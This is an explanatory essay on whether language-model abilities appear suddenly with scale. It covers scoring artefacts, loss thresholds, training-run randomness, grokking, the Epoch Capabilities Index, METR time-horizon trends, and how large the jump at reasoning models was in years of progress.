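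| Chance that each token is right (*p*) | Exact match (*p*<sup>10</sup>) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three of the five wrong tokens but adds less than 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it again to 0.95 removes only another 1.5 wrong tokens but adds 49 points. Someone who looked only at exact match would think the model had learned the task in the second step, although most of the improvement in per-token accuracy came in the first.

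Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with *p* = 0.5 gives one fully correct answer in every 1,024 on average, so it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers would then probably report that it lacked the ability.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can't carry digits tends to get several digits wrong together. But the formula describes the pattern of results fairly well.

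The formula also limits how sharp a jump this kind of scoring can produce. For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers move the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale. If loss falls with the square root of model size, the rise from 10% to 90% requires a model almost 500 times larger. That looks sudden when a model family has only a few sizes, but a developer who increases compute fivefold a year would take years to get from 10% to 90%.

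### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways, beginning with arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Its accuracy fell with each added digit roughly as *p*<sup>*L*</sup> predicts.

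For BIG-Bench they could not question most of the models, so they analysed published scores using a measure of sudden improvement that the benchmark's creators had proposed. If *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the scores of a model family from the smallest model to the largest, then:

emergence score = ± (highest *y* − lowest *y*) / √(median of (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

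The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does. The denominator is the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. A family that scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 has a total gain of 40 and a typical step of 10, so its emergence score is 4. A family that scores 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 has the same total gain, but its typical step is 1 and its emergence score is 40.

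The measure can mislead when the changes are tiny. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 25.3 and 27.3 give an emergence score of 23, although the model has hardly improved and the last gain could be noise. So Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high value only as a hint, and also used Wei's hand-labelled examples.

Of the 39 scoring methods that BIG-Bench's task authors preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence by this measure, and four did in the hand-labelled examples. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases. This is weaker evidence without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two methods, because the most common methods would produce many of the jumps anyway. Some jumps could also appear by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations.

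The researchers could examine LaMDA more closely because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. On some tasks, LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified several in a row correctly.

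These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump where the underlying change is smooth, but not that it produced every jump. The paper warns against reading it as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in a Stanford HAI article about the work, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Replies to the metric objection

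Wei and colleagues had already checked part of this in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were still random, which supports the objection. But when they scored three tasks with methods that give partial credit, the sharp rise still occurred at the same model size. Wei added in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that on one of these tasks, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink. Some tasks therefore have a measure that improves smoothly, but perhaps not all do.

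Wei also argued that exact match is often what people want. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful. This matters for capability unlocks because they are defined partly by usefulness, which often depends on getting the whole answer right. Under the metric objection, many unlocks are therefore still real for the people who use the models, but they are threshold crossings, in which a model improves steadily until it is good enough to be useful.

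Forecasters who track the right underlying measure get some warning of a threshold crossing but none of a true jump. Wei replied that nobody had yet shown that smooth measures could predict the jumps. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei wrote that some other behaviours could not be usefully predicted even from models with half the compute.

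Some results are harder to explain by how tasks are scored. Writing out intermediate steps makes small models worse at reasoning problems and large models much better. On a few other tasks, scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. A rising *p* can never lower the score *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, so these cases need another explanation.

### A threshold in pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether thresholds remain when scoring improves. They trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same data, tokenization and basic design. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion weights and were trained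 on up to 500 billion tokens.

Models with the same pre-training loss got nearly the same scores on 12 English and Chinese tests, whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text did as well as a larger one trained on less. On eight of the tests, scores improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

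Du and colleagues then scored the two exams again using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The threshold was still there. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues showed that this improvement can be empty. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of:

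(1 − 0.25)<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.75

A lower Brier score is better, and before the threshold the models never scored below 0.75. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. A falling Brier score is therefore weak evidence that an ability was growing all along, which also weakens the result for LaMDA.

They proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This can be turned back into a threshold in size. If loss falls towards a floor *L*<sub>∞</sub> as *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*)<sup>α</sup>, with α now positive, and the ability appears at loss η, then a model needs at least this many weights:

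*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × (η − *L*<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup>

One published estimate of α is 0.46. At that value, a model must be about 4.5 times as large to gain an ability that appears only when loss is half as far above the floor.

The results are good evidence that some thresholds are not artefacts of scoring, but the four tests out of 12 that showed a threshold cover only two kinds of task, because each English test has a close Chinese counterpart. Du and colleagues applied continuous scoring to the exams but not to the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain why the mathematics scores were flat at first. Once loss fell below 2.2, scores began to rise gradually rather than jumping.

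The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Models with the same pre-training loss can also differ in ability after further training. For example, o1 and GPT-4o had the same pre-training loss, but o1 scored well above GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Luck between training runs

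Developers usually train a large model only once, so a comparison between sizes normally has one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They studied multiple-choice questions, grammar, and artificial tasks that require handling longer inputs than the model saw in training.

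At some model sizes, the scores split into two clusters, one of runs that had learned the task and one of runs that had not. The share of successful runs rose continuously as models grew. To see how this produces jumps, suppose that a failed run scores 10, a successful run scores 90, and two developers each train one model at every size.

| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Developer A | Developer B |
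|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 70% | 66 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 82 | 90 | 90 |

Both developers see a sudden breakthrough, at model sizes two steps apart, although the average rises steadily by 16 points with each step. The scoring method doesn't explain this kind of jump, which persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They also found that the split into two clusters can itself appear suddenly at a certain size, well before most runs succeed.

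*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. A transformer's attention mechanism has many heads, each of which learns which earlier tokens to draw information from. In experiments on trained language models, altering the activity of a few heads was enough to bring out an ability before the model would have developed it by itself. If an ability depends on a few heads learning the right pattern, chance can determine when it appears.

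The date of a single unlock therefore depends partly on luck. An unlucky training run could be part of the reason GPT-3 failed a test that PaLM passed, and nobody has retrained GPT-3 with ten different random seeds to check.

### Abrupt changes within a single training run

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. The best-known case is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

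Olsson and colleagues found that transformers with at least two layers form these heads in a short period early in training. During that period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve shows a small bump. The heads need two layers, one to record which token came before and one to search for a match, and single-layer models showed no such change. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists the formation of circuits like these among the leading explanations of emergence, along with phase transitions and the combination of simpler skills.

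Grokking is a different kind of sudden change. Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The networks soon memorised the training examples but could only guess at new ones. After many more rounds of training, their accuracy on new examples rose quickly to almost 100%. The loss on the training data drops when an induction head forms, but in grokking it is already close to zero and only performance on new examples improves.

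Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined the inner workings of one of these networks and found that a general method had been developing in it for some time before its test accuracy rose. This gradual progress didn't show in the test score because memorised answers still dominated the output. So even a real jump in a model's behaviour can have gradual causes inside the model.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for sudden changes in a model with 3.6 million weights, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. They trained it five times on a million characters of Shakespeare to predict one letter at a time. At first it produced fragments such as "y" and "yo". About 40% of the way through training, the number of different non-words peaked and then fell sharply, and whole words such as "you" began to replace them. The average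 length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5 over the same period, while the loss curve stayed smooth.

Hong and Hong regard this as a true reorganisation because several different statistics changed together. But their measures depend on dividing the output into correct and incorrect words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. This is the same as exact match, with *L* equal to the length of the word. If the chance of getting each letter right rises smoothly, correct longer words will appear late and fairly quickly. The study shows that sudden changes are visible in small models, but it doesn't rule out the explanation Schaeffer and colleagues gave for large ones.

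A sudden change during training may not show up as a jump between models of different sizes. Every transformer with two or more layers may form induction heads abruptly, but a graph of finished models could show no jump because all of them have already passed that stage.

### What moves a threshold

Experiments from 2026 explain why some abilities appear only in larger models and why the threshold moves. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, started with a simplified network that learns 32 tasks at once. The network can store only a limited number of features, which are the patterns it uses to solve the tasks. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility:

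utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature helps with that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and each task's features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying by each task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature a utility of 0.05. That feature ranks fifth, so the network needs room for at least five features before it learns anything about the rare task. If the rare task makes up 15% of the data instead, its first feature ranks third, and room for three is enough. The threshold falls because the data changed, even though the task is no easier.

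Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They invented two tasks that the ordinary training text was unlikely to contain. One was comparing symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was adding them and taking the remainder. They mixed in examples of these tasks at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch of training data to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. On the addition task, only larger models given frequent examples showed grokking.

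Small models seemed to fail at the rare task because they kept forgetting it. Each rare example moved the weights slightly in the right direction, but updates from ordinary text moved them back before the next one arrived. Larger models had enough capacity to learn both the rare task and ordinary text. Consistent with this, the models did worse when the same number of rare examples arrived in widely spaced groups.

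The result gives some support to Besiroglu's view, because larger models had an advantage that more data of the same kind may not replace. But it also suggests that a model can gain an ability with fewer resources if its training data includes more examples of the task. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion weights and very simple tasks, so they may not describe how frontier models learn to reason.

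The threshold also depends on the observer. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) defines emergence as a relation between what a model family would eventually learn and the level at which an observer starts to count it. How fast the models approach their limit determines where they cross that level. Suppose a family's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Raising the required accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts the allowed error tenfold, which moves the threshold to a model 100 times larger without any change in the models themselves.

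Theorists have not settled how often each explanation applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that scoring or mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while some reflect real transitions in models of limited size or during training. It lists forecasting a threshold from smaller models as an open problem.

### From one task to a broad capability

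Even a real threshold on one task is poor evidence of an unlock across a whole domain. Arithmetic is a narrow domain, yet no single threshold marks when language models learned it. The BIG-Bench results for arithmetic include nearly every pattern. Scores rose smoothly on simple arithmetic and jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on a set of modified problems, while no model did better than chance on multistep arithmetic. In the GPT-3 results, adding one or two more digits raised the threshold by an order of magnitude.

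Average scores can rise smoothly with compute even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each of which a model either has or lacks completely, with thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Each doubling of compute then adds about 60 skills, and each tenfold increase adds 200, which raises the average score by 20 percentage points.

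Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn in roughly this way, acquiring separate skills, or "quanta", starting with the most useful. This could explain why pre-training loss falls so smoothly. If the *n*th most common skill matters for a share of the text proportional to 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, then after a model has learned the first *n* skills, the share that depends on skills it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Learning ten times as many skills therefore cuts the remaining errors by about a factor of ten, which gives the steady power law that researchers see in loss curves. Schaeffer and colleagues called the idea very interesting but did not test it.

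An average jumps only if many skills share a threshold. If 500 of the 1,000 imaginary skills depended on one further skill that appeared at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, many of them would appear together and the average would jump. A broad unlock would have to be more like this. Induction heads are a plausible example, because a model can use the same copying mechanism for names, lists and worked examples.

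The threshold that Du and colleagues found is the best evidence for something similar at larger scale. Scores on two exams and two sets of mathematics problems, in two languages, all began to improve at about the same loss. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, since scores on a reading test with nearly the same format improved smoothly from the start. Du and colleagues suspected that the four tests were simply harder, but they did not identify a shared skill. Scores on eight other tests showed no change at that point.

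## Does overall progress show steps?

If a broad unlock improves many abilities together, it should appear as a step in a measure of overall ability. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of ability to show one. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to cover a wider range by putting many benchmarks on one scale.

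### How the index joins benchmarks

The ECI uses 41 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, measured in the same units, and links them with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code under tight limits, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

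| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point rise in ability adds 20 percentage points to the score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI might therefore see a sudden jump even though ability had risen steadily.

A model tested on two benchmarks can be used to compare models that were tested on only one of them. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which the formula converts to a 10-point lead for B. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, so C is 10 points ahead of B. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities. Ho and colleagues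 first did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so it involves no assumption about whether progress is smooth. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

### The change to a Bayesian method

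Until November 2026, Epoch AI used the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a method that calculates the probability of each possible value, given the scores. A model's published ability is now the average of the resulting probability distribution for its ability, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

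The new method also estimates the chance that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, so the new method makes little difference to the trends.

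The ECI has a weakness with scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Its probability distribution cannot produce them, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of 99.9% could matter because, under the ECI's formula, a model needs to be about 33 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope to have an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%. A model's other scores limit the effect on its final rating.

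### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes of progress on four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. These were the candidate curves, where *t* is the time since the first model in the data:

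| Curve | Formula or shape | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | Possible slope change at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Slight acceleration |
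| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*<sup>2</sup> | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | Growth at a rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the error on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used models released up to June 2024. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after the fitted data. Epoch AI also left out individual data points to see whether the best curve changed, and it selected the models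 in four ways, including one that used only record-setting models and another that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models were better from the start (a level shift) and improved about two to three times as fast (a slope change). Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

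The three results are also less independent than they look, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. The two-line curve relied partly on hindsight. Epoch AI knew which models to put on the second line, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known there would be a second line.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions in reinforcement learning. But the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

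The cause of a break can be unclear even when the break itself is clear. Around the time of o1, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and training them to write out their reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Why an earlier fit put the break in April 2024

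An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using models released up to December 2025, found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later, in September. The same analysis also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024.

The shape of the curve is probably part of the explanation. In September 2026 Epoch AI published updated lines for the ECI, in which reasoning models gain 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. Extending the lines backwards narrows the gap by almost 8 points a year, so they would have met about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A single line that can bend but not jump has to steepen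 before the jump to reach the later models. It can therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if nothing special happened then.

Progress may instead have sped up before o1. In the eleven and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the record for non-reasoning models rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next year it rose by 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. A line drawn through both years averages a flat period and a fast one. If the second year better reflects how fast non-reasoning models were improving by late 2024, the change from 11 points a year to 14 is small.

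The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so its true score could be several points lower and the flat year might not have been flat. Some later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from methods that developers were using to train reasoning models.

### How large a step, in years

AI Impacts has a way to compare jumps in different technologies, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) explains. Extend the previous trend to the date of the advance, measure how far the advance exceeds it, and divide by the old yearly rate:

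size in years = (new level − level expected from the old trend) / old progress per year

By this measure, nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the effectiveness of explosives, as Discover reports.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 88 jumps from 63 events, including smaller and less certain ones. These counts probably exaggerate how common jumps are, because people mostly suggested trends they already thought contained one. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies instead, found 12 with big jumps, and estimated that only about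 four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

For o1, released on 17 December 2024, a simple comparison is with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which held the non-reasoning record that month. In the September 2026 table, o1 has a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.0 Flash has 135.2 (124.3 to 136.9). The difference is 7.5 points. Treating the two errors as independent gives a rough 90% range for the difference:

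low end: 7.5 − √(1.75<sup>2</sup> + 1.76<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 5.0

high end: 7.5 + √(1.05<sup>2</sup> + 10.83<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 18.4

The high end is so far away because the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is very uncertain on the low side. AI Impacts' definition uses the old trend instead of the best rival, so it gives a slightly different answer. The table shows both answers and the gap between the two fitted lines when reasoning models first appeared.

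| Comparison | Lead in points | Years at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 (5.0 to 18.4) | 1.3 (0.8 to 3.1) |
| o1 and the non-reasoning trend that day | 8.4 (3.2 to 13.7) | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) |
| The two trend lines in September 2024 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

The old rate is uncertain too. After Claude 3 Opus, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points a year, and at that pace the lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash equals only eight months of progress. The jump also came in two parts. In September 2024 o1-mini scored 136.6, about four points above the non-reasoning trend, and three months later o1 scored six points higher.

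A jump equal to about a year of progress is noticeable, and o1 scored above the old trend's 90% prediction interval for the next record. But AI Impacts only counts a jump as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress. At 6 points a year, that would be 60 points, roughly the gap between Cerebras-GPT-13B, a weak open model from March 2023, and o1.

The slope change soon mattered more than the jump. If non-reasoning models had kept gaining about 6 points a year, their record would have been close to 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The initial gap between the lines accounts for about five points of that lead of nearly 19. Counting reasoning as a single unlock in 2024 therefore leaves out most of its effect on the index.

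The index can't give a similar estimate for Besiroglu's other two unlocks, game-playing systems and fluent language models. Both arrived before its published trend begins, with GPT-4 in March 2023.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon has units that are easier to understand. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results, using the logarithm of the time a person takes on each task as the measure of difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

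The seven-month doubling time that Patel cited is equivalent to growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This agrees fairly well with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, and a gain of 6 points a year would mean a doubling every ten months.

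Some of the change in METR's trend came from the way it measured older models. In January 2026, METR introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated models it had already tested (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions made the trend line steeper, though METR notes that the new doubling time was still within the error range of the old one.

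The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could therefore make a system's time horizon jump across that range, and the jump would result from how difficulty varies across the tasks.

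The data are also too noisy to determine the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a straight line, two curves that can accelerate and one that levels off, and could not reliably tell them apart. It did not test a line with a break at o1, though it noted that such a line looks like a better fit to METR's original graph than an unbroken one.

The problem is worse at the frontier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or one to two years of progress at the trends above, so it could hide a jump the size of o1's.

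METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure.

### A possible second break in 2026

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

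The reasoning trend from Epoch AI's September table reaches about 168 on the day Fable 5.2 came out, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The new record is about six points above the trend, at the top of the range. A gain of six points took a year before reasoning models, but takes five months at 14 points a year. AI Impacts' measure gives a smaller discontinuity for the same gain when the earlier trend was faster, so a field that keeps accelerating can make larger and larger gains without a large discontinuity.

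The record may instead be part of a second slope change. The best score rose at 11 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and at about 21 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2. These rates exaggerate the difference, because o1 and Fable 5.2 were both above the trend when they came out.

Anthropic's internal version of the index shows a similar change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that progress at the company was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)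 says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

### Does a point on the index mean anything?

The size of a jump depends on the scale, and the ECI has no natural unit. Epoch AI accepts that absolute scores mean nothing by themselves, but argues that differences between scores are meaningful and that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The logistic formula gives this claim some meaning, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by about eight whether it started at 100 or 140.

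Measuring jumps in years removes part of the problem. Doubling every score would double both the jump and the old yearly gain, so the answer would stay the same. But a scale that stretches some parts more than others can still change it. For example, o1's lead of 7.5 points over Gemini 2.0 Flash is worth 1.3 years at the old pace of 6 points a year. Under Epoch AI's rule that time horizons double every 5 points, the lead becomes a factor of 2.8 and the old pace becomes growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. If *H* is the horizon in hours just before the jump, the previous year added 0.56*H* and the jump added 1.83*H*. Extending the hours in a straight line therefore makes the same jump worth 3.2 years.

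Neither scale is simply the correct one. A forecaster could extend the hours exponentially and get 1.3 years again, so the forecast depends on the curve as much as the unit. For example, AI Impacts looked for jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Assuming linear or exponential growth, it found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years by one measure of size and six by another. With a hyperbolic curve, neither measure shows such jumps.

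The acceleration depends less on the choice of scale than the size of the jump does, since it appears in both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. But it still depends on the scale, because someone could always define one on which progress since 2023 was linear.

### Which abilities the index measures

Another objection is that people choose benchmarks to suit current models. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Researchers tend to write new tests for things models can almost do, so abilities far out of reach get little weight. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. Epoch AI replies that it runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. This helps with selective reporting but not with the choice of tests.

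Newman's objection to treating AI ability as one number also applies to the ECI. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but can only guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale. By its estimates, as of August 2026 AI had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, roughly matched a skilled generalist on long tasks, and still trailed experts on abstract puzzles. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the four abilities became stable only after the researchers added assumptions about how people and model families should rank.

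The most serious objection to counting unlocks is that the acceleration may not be general. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML complicates this explanation because it is also an automatically scored programming test, yet it is not among the three. The gains on a task may depend not only on its subject but also on whether it resembles the tasks used in training, including how many attempts and what tools the model gets.

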